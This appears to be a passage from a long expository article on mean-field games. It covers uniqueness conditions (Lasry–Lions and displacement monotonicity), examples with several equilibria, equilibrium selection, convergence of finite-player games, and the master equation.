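The difference μ − ν is positive where μ puts more players than ν and negative where it puts fewer. The inequality holds if costs tend to rise where the crowd grows, so that players prefer less crowded places. If the motorway's share of drivers rises from r to q, its travel time rises by 20(q − r) minutes while the old road's stays the same, so the integral is 20(q − r)². In the game with the average pick, players prefer what others pick, so the integral is minus the square of the difference between the two averages.

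If the inequality is strict whenever μ and ν differ, a one-shot game has at most one equilibrium. Cardaliaguet proves this in two lines. If μ and ν are both equilibria, then neither crowd's players could do better on average by copying the other crowd:

∫ F(x, μ) μ(dx) ≤ ∫ F(x, μ) ν(dx) and ∫ F(x, ν) ν(dx) ≤ ∫ F(x, ν) μ(dx).

Adding these and collecting terms gives ∫ (F(x, μ) − F(x, ν)) (μ − ν)(dx) ≤ 0, so μ = ν.

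The cost can depend on the whole distribution of players instead of the density at the player's own position. In another of Cardaliaguet's examples, F(·, μ) is the function w that solves −Δw = μ in a region and is zero on its boundary. One can think of w as the temperature in a room whose walls are kept cold, where people give off heat and dislike warmth. If two crowds produce temperatures w₁ and w₂, the integral equals ∫ |D(w₁ − w₂)|² dx, which is positive unless the crowds are the same.

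Strictness is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. In rock-paper-scissors, what one action gains against another, the other loses, so the integral is zero for every pair of crowds, yet there is still only one equilibrium.

### The same argument over time

Now let (u, μ) and (v, ν) be two solutions of the mean-field game system with the same starting distribution, and let F and G both be Lasry–Lions monotone. Multiply the difference between the two backward equations by μ − ν, multiply the difference between the two forward equations by u − v, integrate over space and add. The noise terms cancel after integration by parts, and the terms that contain slopes combine into a square:

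d/dt ∫ (u − v)(μ − ν) dx = −½ ∫ |Du − Dv|² (μ + ν) dx − ∫ (F(x, μ_t) − F(x, ν_t)) (μ − ν) dx.

The right side is never positive, so the integral on the left can't increase. It starts at zero, because μ_0 = ν_0, and ends at ∫ (G(x, μ_T) − G(x, ν_T)) (μ_T − ν_T) dx, which is at least zero. It must therefore be zero throughout. Both terms on the right must then be zero too, so Du = Dv wherever either crowd has players. This means μ and ν solve the same Fokker–Planck equation with the same initial condition, so μ = ν, and the backward equation gives u = v.

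The square also has a meaning in the game. By the earlier identity for J(α), the integral of ½|Du − Dv|²ν over space and time is what a player loses if she uses the policy from the second equilibrium while the crowd follows the first. The proof is therefore the one-shot proof again. Call the two equilibrium policies π and ρ. Adding J(π; μ) ≤ J(ρ; μ) and J(ρ; ν) ≤ J(π; ν) gives

[J(π; μ) − J(π; ν)] − [J(ρ; μ) − J(ρ; ν)] ≤ 0.

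Each bracket compares the cost of one policy in two different crowds. If the crowd doesn't affect how players move, someone who uses π has the distribution μ_t at time t in either crowd. If the cost is also the sum of a part that depends on the action and a part that depends on the crowd, the action part cancels inside each bracket, leaving only the Lasry–Lions integrals of F and G. When these can't be negative, both inequalities must be equalities, so ρ is also a best response to μ. If each flow has only one best response, π = ρ. This version of the argument also works in discrete time, and it shows why the theorem makes two further assumptions.

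The first is that the cost separates the action from the distribution. This fails in the earlier example where moving through a dense crowd is harder, because a player's movement cost is ½(1 + μ(x))|a|². Her movement costs in the two crowds then don't cancel, and the monotonicity of F gives no control over the difference.

The other condition is that the crowd doesn't affect the players' movements. Suppose everyone starts on the left bank of a river, and an attempt to cross costs 0.5 and succeeds with a probability equal to the share of players who attempt it. Finishing on the left costs 1, and on either bank a player also pays 0.1 times the share of players there. These costs are strictly monotone, but everyone trying and nobody trying are both equilibria. If everyone tries, everyone crosses and pays 0.6, while a player who stayed behind would pay 1. If nobody tries, everyone pays 1.1, while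 a lone player who tried would fail and pay 1.6.

Cecchin, Di Persio and Fraccarolo (2026), in *A Uniqueness Result for Finite-State Mean Field Games with Non-Separable Hamiltonian*, allow some influence of this kind. Their players jump between d states at a rate that is the sum of a part they choose and a part b(x, μ) that depends on the crowd. Differentiating the same integral as before now leaves an extra term, which contains b(x, μ) − b(x, ν) and can have either sign. To outweigh it, they require the Lasry–Lions sum for the running cost to be at least C times the square of Σ_x |μ(x) − ν(x)|, where

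C > d(d − 1)(9L² + 2ML).

L measures how strongly b depends on the distribution, and M is the largest difference between the values of two states. When the condition holds, there is only one equilibrium on any horizon. With L = 0.1 and M = 1, C must exceed 0.58 for two states and 26 for ten. If the running cost is κ times the share of players in one's own state, then C = κ/d, so κ must exceed about 1.2 for two states and 261 for ten. M also tends to grow with κ, so the condition is realistic mainly for games with few states in which the crowd has little effect on movement.

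### Ties and empty places

Even with separate costs and independent movements, Lasry–Lions monotonicity can fail to guarantee a unique equilibrium when there is no noise. Graber and Mészáros (2022), in *On Monotonicity Conditions for Mean Field Games*, construct a family of games where this happens. In one such game, everyone starts at 0, moves for one unit of time at a cost of ½α², and incurs a final cost of φ(X_T) times the population's average of φ. Here φ(x) = 2 − |x| between −1 and 1, and φ(x) = 1 elsewhere. The Lasry–Lions integral is the square of the difference between two populations' averages of φ, so the cost is monotone.

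In equilibrium the average of φ must be 1. A player's best choice is then to go to 1 or to −1, for a total cost of 1.5, compared with 2 for staying at 0. The crowd can split between 1 and −1 in any proportion, including everyone going the same way. Monotonicity determines the players' cost, but not where they go. If their movements are noisy, each flow again has only one best response, and only the symmetric equilibrium remains.

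There is another gap where there are no players, because the square |Du − Dv|² is weighted by μ + ν and so does not show that Du = Dv there. Ferreira, Gomes and Tada (2025), in *An Introduction to Monotonicity Methods in Mean-Field Games*, close this gap for a stationary game where players leave at a constant rate and new ones arrive everywhere. If the density were zero at some point, it would have a minimum there, so its slope would also be zero and deliberate movement would bring nobody in or out. But new players would still arrive, so the density must be positive everywhere, and the proof determines u as well as μ.

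### Displacement monotonicity

Lasry–Lions monotonicity restricts how the cost changes with the crowd, but not how it changes with the player's own position. Displacement monotonicity restricts both. Let X and X′ be random positions with distributions μ and μ′. The condition on G is

E[ (D_xG(X, μ) − D_xG(X′, μ′)) · (X − X′) ] ≥ 0

for all such X and X′, however they are paired. D_xG is the marginal cost of being a little further along. If we pair each member of one crowd with a member of another, the partner who is further along must, on average, have the higher marginal cost. If G doesn't depend on the crowd at all, this is ordinary convexity. Graber and Mészáros note that the condition always implies that G is convex in the player's position.

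The uniqueness proof follows individual players, as Carmona and Delarue did. Give each player the same starting point and the same shocks in both equilibria. Let X and X′ be her two positions, and Y and Y′ her two marginal costs, so that her velocities are −Y and −Y′. The shocks cancel in X − X′, and

d/dt E[(Y − Y′)·(X − X′)] = −E|Y − Y′|² − E[ (D_xF(X, μ_t) − D_xF(X′, μ′_t))·(X − X′) ].

If F and G are displacement monotone, this expectation starts at zero, can't increase and ends at zero or above, so Y = Y′ throughout and the player moves the same way in both equilibria. The argument doesn't need noise, and common noise would cancel too. Graber and Mészáros trace the condition to Ahuja's work on games with common noise.

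The linear-quadratic example shows how the two conditions differ. With c = T = 1, the final cost is G = ½(x − s·m)², where m is the population's mean position. For two crowds with means m and m′, the Lasry–Lions integral is −s(m − m′)², which is never negative if s ≤ 0. The displacement expectation is

E|X − X′|² − s(m − m′)² ≥ (1 − s)(m − m′)²,

so displacement monotonicity holds if s ≤ 1. Players with s between 0 and 1 want to follow the crowd, but only part of the way.

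As before, a guess z for the final mean produces (m_0 + sz)/2, which equals z for exactly one value of z unless s = 2:

| s | Lasry–Lions monotone | Displacement monotone | Repeated guessing contracts | Final mean if m_0 = 1 | Final mean if m_0 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | yes | yes | no | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | no | yes | yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1.5 | no | no | yes | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | no | no | no | none | every number |
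| 3 | no | no | no | −1 | 0 |

At s = −3 the equilibrium is unique, even though repeated guesses move away from it. In this example every Lasry–Lions monotone cost is also displacement monotone, but only because the term ½x² is convex. The game with φ above is Lasry–Lions monotone but not displacement monotone, because φ has a peak at 0.

### Games with a potential

The thresholds 0, 1 and 2 all come from one function. In a potential game the cost F is the derivative of a function Φ of the distribution, as on Pigou's two roads. Every minimiser of Φ is an equilibrium, and so is any other distribution from which Φ doesn't fall, to first order, in any direction. In the game with the average pick m, Φ = −½m², which is smallest at m = 1. But m = 0 is also an equilibrium, even though Φ is largest there.

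If Φ is strictly convex, meaning that any mixture of two different distributions has a lower value than the corresponding average of their values, then Φ has at most one minimiser and there is no other equilibrium. This condition is Lasry–Lions monotonicity again, because the derivative of a convex function is monotone. In the riverbank game, where the cost of standing at x is x² plus the density there, Φ = ∫ (x²μ + ½μ²) dx is strictly convex, so the equilibrium found earlier is the only one.

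In a game over time, the imaginary controller from the second note by Lasry and Lions minimises total movement costs plus the potential. For the linear-quadratic example, the potential of the final cost is ½E|X_T|² − (s/2)m_T². For a horizon T, the part of the controller's total that depends on the final mean z is

(z − m_0)²/(2T) + ½(1 − s)z².

With T = 1 this is a parabola that opens upward for s < 2 and downward for s > 2. The equilibrium is at its turning point, so at s = 3 the equilibrium is the controller's worst choice of mean. At s = 2 the parabola becomes a straight line, which has no turning point if m_0 = 1 and is flat if m_0 = 0.

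The two monotonicity conditions correspond to different ways of getting from one crowd to another. If we mix the two crowds, E|X_T|² changes linearly, so the potential's curvature comes only from −(s/2)m_T², and the potential is convex when s ≤ 0. If each player instead moves in a straight line to her partner's position, E|X_T|² is convex along the path, which raises the threshold to 1. Movement costs raise it further, to Lacker's critical value 1 + 1/T, because they penalise a large change in the mean. Every s above 1 equals this critical value for some horizon T, so s ≤ 1 is exactly the range in which the equilibrium exists and is unique for every horizon and every start.

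### Comparing only the crowds that can occur

At s = 3 there is one equilibrium, although none of the conditions in the table holds. Everything depends on a single number z, and the error in a guess, z − (m_0 + sz)/2, falls steadily as z rises, so it can cross zero only once. Graber and Mészáros turn this into a general condition. They summarise the crowd by the quantity that players respond to, and require the error in that quantity to be strictly monotone.

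Suppose players move without noise, choosing a velocity α at a running cost of ½α², and face a terminal cost of σX_T, where σ is the population's average of ψ(X_T) and ψ is an increasing function. Everyone moves left at speed σ, so in equilibrium σ must equal the average of ψ(X_0 − Tσ). This average falls or stays the same as σ rises, so at most one σ works. The game is neither Lasry–Lions monotone nor displacement monotone unless ψ is a straight line, because one population can have a higher average position than another but a lower average of ψ. Such pairs violate both conditions, but they never arise when comparing possible equilibria, because the final populations are all shifts of the same initial population.

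Graber and Matter (2024), in *New Uniqueness Results for a Mean Field Game of Controls*, apply this method to firms that extract an exhaustible resource and respond to the path of total production. They prove uniqueness for examples that are not Lasry–Lions monotone, and think that recent theorems on such markets could drop the assumption that firms affect one another only weakly. Their model leaves out noise and the constraint that a firm's stock can't fall below zero, so this is still unproved for more realistic models.

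Wang and Xia (2026), in *Kernel-Based Heterogeneous Mean Field Games on a Continuum Type Space*, consider players of many types, each of whom responds to her own weighted average of the other types' mean positions. Their existence theorem requires the weights to be small, but their separate condition for uniqueness can hold even when repeated guessing doesn't contract. This condition resembles displacement monotonicity, with positions and marginal costs compared across all the types together. For example, if a player of each type finally pays ½(x − s·average)², the final cost satisfies the condition when s times the norm of the weights is below 1. The norm is the largest factor by which the weighting can magnify a profile of means.

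### Two apps and three equilibria

According to Graber and Matter, Bardi and Fischer showed in 2019 that games without Lasry–Lions monotonicity can have several equilibria when the horizon is long. Games with two states are among the simplest examples. Alekos Cecchin, Paolo Dai Pra, Markus Fischer and Guglielmo Pelino studied one that can be illustrated with two messaging apps, A and B. Users can switch apps at any rate a, at a cost of ½a² per unit of time. At time T, a user has a terminal cost of −M if she is on A and M if she is on B, where M is the share of users on A minus the share on B. Users therefore want to be with the majority, and the Lasry–Lions integral for two populations with values M and M′ is −(M − M′)².

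Suppose half the users start on each app and expect a final lead M > 0 for A. Users of A stay. The backward equation shows that users of B switch at the rate 2M/(1 + M(T − t)), so a fraction 1/(1 + MT)² of them are still on B at the end. The forecast is correct if

M = 1 − 1/(1 + MT)².

With T = 1, this equation has the solutions M = 0 and M ≈ 0.618, and by symmetry there is a third equilibrium at −0.618. If T is at most ½, only M = 0 remains, because users have too little time to make a forecast come true by acting on it. Smooth games typically have only one equilibrium over a short horizon, because the map from guess to result is usually a contraction. With T = 1, there is also only one equilibrium if more than about 59% of users start on the same app.

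### Choosing among equilibria

One proposal is to choose the equilibrium with the lowest average cost. In the app game, everyone has a cost of 0 at the even split, M = 0. When M ≈ 0.618, the average cost is lower, at −0.236, but users who start on B have a cost of 0.146 and would prefer the even split. The rule also doesn't distinguish between the equilibrium where A wins and the one where B wins. Other proposals keep only the equilibria that finite-player games approach as the number of players grows, or add random shocks and let them shrink to zero.

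Graber (2025), in *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium*, uses shrinking random shocks. The name comes from Reinhard Selten, who proposed in 1975 keeping only the equilibria that survive when players choose every strategy with at least a small probability, as if their hands trembled. A game over time has too many strategies for that, so Graber's players instead follow their best response plus a small random jitter, and continually update the forecast of the final outcome.

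The method covers games in which players respond to a single number σ. In one of Graber's examples, players again have a movement cost of ½α² and a final cost of σX_T, but σ is now 1 if the population's final mean is below 0, and 0 otherwise. Let T = 1 and let everyone start at 0.3. If players expect σ = 0, they stay at 0.3, so σ is 0 as expected. If they expect σ = 1, they all move to −0.7, so σ is 1 as expected. With jitter, there is only one consistent forecast for each starting position. As the jitter shrinks, this forecast tends to 1 if the starting mean is between 0 and ½, and to 0 if it is between ½ and 1. Players who start at 0.3 should therefore expect σ = 1, so in this case the method selects the equilibrium with the lower cost, −0.2 per player instead of 0.

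Graber bounds the error for small jitter only on average over the starting positions, and points out that the selected value need not be an equilibrium. If we reverse the rule, so that σ = 1 when the final mean is at least 0, players who start at 0.3 have no equilibrium, because whichever value of σ they expect, they act in a way that makes it wrong. The method still returns σ = 0.3, a value that σ can never take. Graber also stresses that the choice of perturbation is a modelling decision, and that other random perturbations can select other equilibria.

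## What does the equilibrium say about a finite population?

Real populations are finite, so the practical value of a mean-field equilibrium depends on how it relates to the game with N players. Under mild conditions, if N is large and all players use the mean-field policy, that policy is nearly optimal for each of them. But the N-player game can also have equilibria that stay far from every mean-field equilibrium, however large N is.

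### If everyone uses the mean-field policy

In the mean-field equilibrium of the one-period stay-or-move game, players move with probability 0.4, and both actions have a cost of 0.6. In a game with N players, if the other N − 1 use this policy, a player who stays has an expected cost of (1 + 0.6(N − 1))/N = 0.6 + 0.4/N, because she is part of the crowd at L. A player who moves has an expected cost of 0.6 + 0.6/N. Always staying therefore gives an expected cost 0.08/N lower than randomising, a difference of 0.008 when there are ten players.

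Huang and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for their 2006 model. Their proof gives each player an imaginary copy that starts in the same place, is subject to the same noise and uses the same feedback law, but responds to the equilibrium flow instead of the real crowd. The copies don't affect one another, so they are independent. By the law of large numbers, the average effect of N copies on a player differs from the effect of the equilibrium flow by order 1/√N. The real players differ from their copies only because of this error, which grows as they react to one another's deviations from their copies. Gronwall's lemma bounds the growth, so each player stays within order 1/√N of her copy until time T.

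Now suppose one player deviates. Her position enters the others' equations with weight 1/N, so she shifts their paths by at most C/N, whatever she does. Her cost is then within order 1/√N of the cost of the same deviation in the mean-field game, where no deviation has a lower cost than the equilibrium policy. She therefore gains at most order 1/√N by deviating.

If there are several classes of player, the bound also includes the largest error in the assumed class proportions. When each player's class is random, this error also shrinks like 1/√N. But if the model assumes that half the vehicles are lorries and the true share is 60%, adding vehicles doesn't shrink it.

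The bound can overstate the loss. In the stay-or-move game the loss is of order 1/N, because the cost is linear in the shares and chance fluctuations average out. For costs with a kink, the loss can be of order 1/√N. Suppose each player starts at L or R by the toss of a fair coin, and can then do nothing, at cost 0, or take a gamble that costs |μ(L) − ½|, where μ(L) is the share at L. In a continuum exactly half the players start at L, so the gamble costs nothing and everyone gambling is an equilibrium. Among N players the gamble costs about 0.4/√N on average, which is 0.04 for 100 players.

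The theorem of Huang and colleagues covers only deviations to rules that depend on time and the player's own state. A player who observes everyone could also react to fluctuations in the crowd. They allow such deviations when the crowd enters the equations only through averages that multiply the player's own terms or are added to them. The possible gain from deviating still tends to zero as the population grows, but they give no rate of convergence.

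For discrete-time games, Saldi and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there is a number N(ε) such that, with at least N(ε) players, the mean-field policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium against deviations that use only the time and the player's own state. The proof works forward one period at a time. Given everyone's current state and the common policy, the next states are independent draws, so the new empirical distribution is close to its expected value. Because costs and transitions vary continuously with the distribution, a small error in one period causes only a small error in the next.

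Saldi and colleagues also assume that the policy varies continuously with the state. To see why, suppose players on a line start at −1 or 1 with equal probability, then all move to their average position. With a continuum of players, that average is exactly 0, so an optimal policy has to prescribe a good action only at 0 and may prescribe a terrible one everywhere else. With 101 players, the average is never exactly 0, so they would all take the terrible action. A continuous policy prescribes nearly the same action close to 0 as at 0.

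### How the error grows with the horizon

Huang and colleagues note that the constant in their bound may depend on T, and Gronwall's lemma allows it to grow exponentially with T. The following game shows that such growth can occur.

Each player is in state A or B and starts in either with probability ½. If a share m of players is in A, then in the next period each player is in A with probability 2m − ½, or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it exceeds 1. After T periods, when the share in A is m_T, each player chooses between a safe option, which costs ½, and an open one, which costs 4(m_T − ½)². With a continuum of players, m stays at ½, so the open option costs 0 and everyone takes it.

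With 10,000 players, the starting share differs from ½ by about 0.005, and this error doubles each period. The average cost of the open option is about 0.0085 for T = 3, 0.39 for T = 6 and 0.95 for T = 10. By period 10, nearly everyone is usually in the same state, and a player who switches to the safe option lowers their cost by about 0.45. With a hundred times as many players, the starting error is a tenth as large, so it takes only three or four more periods to reach the same size. To keep the error at a given size, N has to grow like 4^T.

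Discounting limits the loss from using the mean-field policy in a finite population, but the loss can still shrink very slowly as N grows. Suppose players face the same choice in every period and the discount factor is β = 0.9. The mean-field policy then goes wrong at about the time t when 4^t = N, and the loss is proportional to β^t. To halve the loss, that time must be six or seven periods later, which requires about 9,000 times as many players.

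The horizon does not cause this problem if errors in the crowd's distribution shrink over time. If the probability of being in A were ¼ + ½m, each period would halve the error, and m would stay within about 0.006 of ½ at all times with 10,000 players. It also helps if players observe m_T, because they can then take the open option only when it costs less than ½. In the continuum, this population-dependent policy leads to the same behaviour as the original one, but it also works among N players.

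### Do one-shot equilibria converge?

Now let the N players be in equilibrium in their own game. For a one-shot game with a compact action set and a continuous cost F, Lacker shows that their behaviour must approach a mean-field equilibrium. Let a₁, …, a_N be an ε_N-Nash equilibrium for each N, with ε_N → 0, and let μ^N be the empirical distribution of the actions. If player i switches to an action b, the distribution becomes μ^N_i, and by definition

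F(a_i, μ^N) ≤ F(b, μ^N_i) + ε_N.

Averaging over all the players gives

∫ F(a, μ^N) μ^N(da) ≤ (1/N) Σ_i F(b, μ^N_i) + ε_N.

Since the set of distributions on a compact set is compact, some subsequence of μ^N converges to a distribution μ. One player's switch moves μ^N by at most C/N, so along this subsequence every μ^N_i converges to μ as well. As F is continuous, the limit of the inequality is

∫ F(a, μ) μ(da) ≤ F(b, μ) for every b,

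which is the definition of a mean-field Nash equilibrium. If the mean-field game has only one equilibrium, the whole sequence converges to it.

Lacker also proves a converse. If μ is a mean-field equilibrium and N players draw their actions independently from it, then with probability one their actions form an ε_N-Nash equilibrium, with ε_N → 0 as N → ∞. A mean-field equilibrium can therefore provide approximate pure-strategy equilibria for finite games that have no exact ones. One example is rock-paper-scissors in which each player's cost is the share of players who beat her minus the share she beats. With two or more players, this game has no exact equilibrium in pure strategies, but with 99 players, 33 playing each action is a (1/99)-Nash equilibrium.

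The ε_N in the converse is necessary. In Lacker's game, each player's cost is −a times the average action, where a is the player's own action. "All 0" is a mean-field equilibrium of this game, but when a player's own action counts in the average, "all 1" is the only exact equilibrium among N players. Exact equilibria therefore never approach "all 0" as N grows.

Lacker suggests a variant in which it makes no difference whether a player's own action counts towards the average. Each player picks an action a, either 0 or 1, at cost −a(m − r), where m is the average action and r is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The mean-field equilibria are "all 0", "all 1" and a split in which a share r picks 1. If N players can't randomise, no split is an equilibrium. Suppose k players pick 1 and each player looks only at the others. Those who pick 1 need (k − 1)/(N − 1) ≥ r and those who pick 0 need k/(N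 − 1) ≤ r, which can't both hold. Counting a player's own action leads to the same contradiction. If players can randomise and each looks only at the others, picking 1 with probability r is an exact equilibrium, and it converges to the split as N grows.

### Threats that disappear in the limit

In games over time, N-player equilibria can fail to converge even when the mean-field equilibrium is unique. Doncel and colleagues show this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players cooperate or defect in each round. If a share M cooperates, a cooperator's cost is −2M and a defector's is −3M − (1 − M), which is always lower by 1. In the one-shot mean-field game, everyone therefore defects and has a cost of −1, although universal cooperation would lower the cost to −2.

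Among N players who repeat the game indefinitely and see the shares after each round, cooperation can be an equilibrium. Each player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. A player who defects first gains at most 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so defecting isn't worthwhile if the discount factor β is at least ½, however large N is. In a continuum, one player's defection does not change M, so nobody reacts to it. She can defect in every round at a cost of −3, so the cooperative strategy is not an equilibrium.

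The same thing can happen in games with a known end. Backward induction rules out cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, so Doncel and colleagues add a third action, punishing. The table gives a player's cost when all the others take the same action.

| Own action | Others cooperate | Others defect | Others punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Defect | 0 | 2 | 4 |
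| Punish | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Everyone defecting is an equilibrium of one round, and so is everyone punishing, so the punishment is credible even in the last round. Doncel and colleagues use these costs in continuous time, but three rounds are enough to show the idea. The players agree to cooperate in the first round and defect in the other two, but to punish in both if anyone defects in the first. Keeping the agreement costs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and breaking it costs 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. In a continuum, a single defection does not trigger the punishment, so breaking the agreement costs only 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. No one cooperates in any mean-field equilibrium, and each player's cost is at least 6. An equilibrium with a cost of 5 therefore exists for every finite N but not in the limit.

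These equilibria are fragile in large populations because they depend on everyone noticing a single defection and reacting to it in full. If each of 1,000 players defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, the chance that a round passes without a defection is about 0.00004, and cooperation collapses almost at once. Doncel and colleagues also prove that if players use only the time and their own state, every sequence of approximate equilibria with errors tending to zero has a subsequence that converges to a mean-field equilibrium. The result assumes that costs are continuous in the distribution and that transition rates change at most proportionally with it.

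### Open-loop and closed-loop strategies

In continuous time, there is a similar distinction based on what players can react to. Under an open-loop strategy, a player chooses her velocity as a function of the time, the starting positions and the random shocks so far. If another player deviates, the shocks stay the same, so nobody else's velocity changes. Under a closed-loop strategy, she uses a feedback rule α^i(t, x_1, …, x_N) that depends on everyone's current position, so when another player deviates and changes position, the others react.

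In an open-loop equilibrium, a player still accounts for her own weight in the average. In the linear-quadratic example each player wants to finish near half the final mean, and c = T = m_0 = 1. If her own position counts in that mean, the expected final mean among N players is

1/(1 + ½(1 − 1/(2N))),

which is 0.678 for ten players and 0.668 for 100, compared with 0.667 in the mean-field equilibrium. In a closed-loop equilibrium, she also expects the others to follow her a little. Each of them changes course by order 1/N, so their average does too.

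To find a closed-loop equilibrium one has to solve N coupled equations, called the Nash system. Let v^i(t, x_1, …, x_N) be the equilibrium cost of player i from time t onward when the players are at x_1, …, x_N. In the standard game, where dX = α dt + √2 dB and moving costs ½|α|², she uses the velocity −D_{x_i}v^i, and

−∂_t v^i − Σ_j Δ_{x_j} v^i + ½|D_{x_i} v^i|² + Σ_{j≠i} D_{x_j}v^j · D_{x_j}v^i = F(x_i, μ^{N,i}),

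with v^i = G(x_i, μ^{N,i}) at time T. Here μ^{N,i} is the empirical distribution of the other players. The equation is the backward equation of the mean-field game with extra terms for the others' movements. Player j moves with velocity −D_{x_j}v^j, and D_{x_j}v^i measures how much this matters to player i. Each such term is small when N is large, but there are N − 1 of them, so their sum does not disappear.

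### The master equation

Since the players are interchangeable, v^i should depend on the others only through their distribution. Lions therefore proposed, in his lectures at the Collège de France, that for large N

v^i(t, x_1, …, x_N) ≈ U(t, x_i, μ^{N,i}),

where U(t, x, μ) is the cost to a player at x when the population has distribution μ at time t. The value function u_t(x) of the mean-field system covers only the one flow that starts from μ_0, whereas U covers every possible crowd.

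Replacing v^i by U in the Nash system requires a derivative with respect to μ. Let D_mU(t, x, μ, y) be the effect on U of moving the players at y, so that if everyone shifts by a small amount hφ(y), U changes by about h ∫ D_mU · φ dμ. One player among N − 1 has a weight of 1/(N − 1), so D_{x_j}v^i is approximately D_mU(t, x_i, μ, x_j)/(N − 1). The sum over the other players becomes an average over the population, and the result is the master equation:

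−∂_tU − Δ_xU + ½|D_xU|² − ∫ div_y D_mU(t, x, μ, y) μ(dy) + ∫ D_mU(t, x, μ, y) · D_xU(t, y, μ) μ(dy) = F(x, μ),

with U(T, x, μ) = G(x, μ). The two integrals account for the movement of the crowd, first by noise and then by choice. If (u, μ) solves the mean-field system, then U(t, x, μ_t) = u_t(x) along its flow. With common noise the flow is random, but U is still an ordinary function, and the equation gains second derivatives in μ.

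In the linear-quadratic example the solution is explicit. Let m be the mean of μ and let

z = m/(1 + c(1 − s)(T − t))

be the final mean that players forecast from it. Then

U(t, x, μ) = ½k(t)(x − sz)² + ln(1 + c(T − t)), with k(t) = c/(1 + c(T − t)).

The example also shows how a solution can break down. With c = 1 and s = 1.5, the denominator in z is 1 − (T − t)/2, which is zero at t = T − 2. As t decreases toward T − 2, the same small change in the current mean causes an ever larger change in the forecast, so U is not smooth on any horizon longer than 2. If s ≤ 1, the denominator is always at least 1.

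### The convergence theorem of Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions

Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions used the master equation to prove that closed-loop equilibria converge, in work they published as a book in 2019. Cardaliaguet (2016), in *Mean field games: the master equation and the mean field limit*, summarises the result. The players move in a space that wraps around at its edges, F and G are smooth and Lasry–Lions monotone, and the Hamiltonian is Lipschitz with bounded derivatives, a condition that Cardaliaguet calls very strong. The master equation then has exactly one smooth solution U, with or without common noise, and

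|v^i(t, x_1, …, x_N) − U(t, x_i, μ^N)| ≤ C/N

for all positions of the players.

This comparison uses the players' actual positions. If one knows only the distribution μ_0 from which the other players draw their positions, the error in a player's expected cost is of order N^{−1/d} in dimension d ≥ 3, because N random points leave gaps of about this size. For a million players, N^{−1/d} is 0.01 in three dimensions and 0.1 in six. By the same theorem, a player's path stays on average within CN^{−1/(d+8)} of the path of a player who responds to the limiting crowd. Without common noise, these limiting paths are independent.

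The proof is difficult because little is known directly about the functions v^i. Nothing obvious prevents one player's position from having a large effect on another's cost, as a single defection did in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof therefore starts from U. The functions u^i = U(t, x_i, μ^{N,i}) solve the Nash system up to an error of order 1/N, and one player's position changes another's u^i by at most C/N. The proof then compares u^i with v^i along the players' equilibrium paths and uses Gronwall's lemma again to show that they are close.

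N points have no density, so a cost that depends on the density at a player's exact position has to be computed by averaging the crowd over a small neighbourhood. The neighbourhood may shrink as N grows, but not too fast. Cardaliaguet reports convergence without common noise if the neighbourhood's width is N^{−b} with b below 1/(3d(d + 1)), which is 1/6 on a line (d = 1). For a million players on a road of length 1, this condition requires a width above 0.1, although neighbours are only about a millionth apart.

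### What mathematicians have settled since 2016

In his notes, Cardaliaguet calls convergence without monotone costs the main open question. Without monotone costs, the master equation can develop singularities, and he writes that nothing is known after they appear. Lacker settled much of this question in 2020. Jackson and Mészáros (2025), in *Quantitative Convergence for Displacement Monotone Mean Field Games of Controls*, call his paper a breakthrough. Lacker's proof uses compactness instead of the master equation, as earlier proofs for open-loop equilibria did, so it doesn't need the mean-field equilibrium to be unique. The proof gives no rate of convergence, and the limits are weak equilibria, which may involve extra shared randomness.

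The app game shows where such randomness can come from. Half the users start on each app, and with T = 1 there is one equilibrium in which A wins and another in which B wins. If users can see one another's starting app, they could treat one particular user's as a public coin toss. Everyone expects A to win if she starts on A, and B to win otherwise. Acting on that forecast makes it come true, so nobody gains much by ignoring it. As N grows, her share of the population shrinks to zero, but her starting app still determines which app wins, so the limit is a lottery between two mean-field equilibria.

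Rates of convergence still depend on some form of monotonicity. Jackson and Mészáros obtain them under displacement monotonicity, for games on the whole space in which costs may depend on the others' actions as well as their positions. They also allow common noise and Hamiltonians that grow quadratically, which relaxes Cardaliaguet's very strong condition. The expected squared distance between the N-player crowd and the mean-field crowd is at most of order N^{−1/2} in dimensions below 4 and N^{−2/d} in dimensions above 4. In one dimension, this bounds the distance itself by order N^{−1/4}, which is about 0.03 for a million players, ignoring constants. The earlier bound on paths, N^{−1/9}, is about 0.22 for the same number of players.

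In the N-player game, a player's open-loop and closed-loop equilibrium paths typically differ by only order 1/N, much less than either path's distance from the mean-field limit. So in these games it hardly matters whether players can react to one another's positions.

The theorem allows some failure of monotonicity if the game is short enough. For the linear-quadratic example with c = 1, the requirement becomes 1 − T(s − 1) > 0, or s < 1 + 1/T, and the equilibrium breaks down at exactly s = 1 + 1/T. The example does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because the theorem also requires the cost to change with the crowd at a bounded rate.

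When players respond to one another's actions, their best actions must also be solved for together. Suppose moving at speed a costs ½a² + κaā, where ā is the average speed, and a player's marginal cost of position is p. Her best speed is then −p − κā. Averaging over players gives ā = −p̄ − κā, where p̄ is the average of p, and this has one solution if κ ≠ −1. For general costs, players must solve an equation for the whole distribution of positions and actions at every moment. Earlier work on the master equation for such games mostly assumed that the solution exists and depends smoothly on the crowd.

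Jackson and Mészáros (2026), in *Unconditional Well-Posedness of the Master Equation for Monotone Mean Field Games of Controls*, prove this from conditions on the costs alone. They show that the master equation has exactly one smooth solution if the costs are regular enough and either Lasry–Lions or displacement monotone, or if the horizon is short. The earlier proof used U to control the N-player functions v^i. Jackson and Mészáros instead bound the derivatives of the v^i uniformly in N, extract a convergent subsequence, and show that its limit solves the master equation.

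## How is an equilibrium computed or learned?

The most direct way to look for a mean-field Nash equilibrium is repeated best response, which computes the best response to a guessed population flow and uses the resulting flow as the next guess. This fails in the one-period stay-or-move game, where p is the share of movers, staying costs 1 − p, moving costs p + 0.2, and the equilibrium is p = 0.4. If the guess is p = 0, everyone's best response is to move, so the next guess is p = 1. Everyone's best response is then to stay, which returns the guess to p = 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

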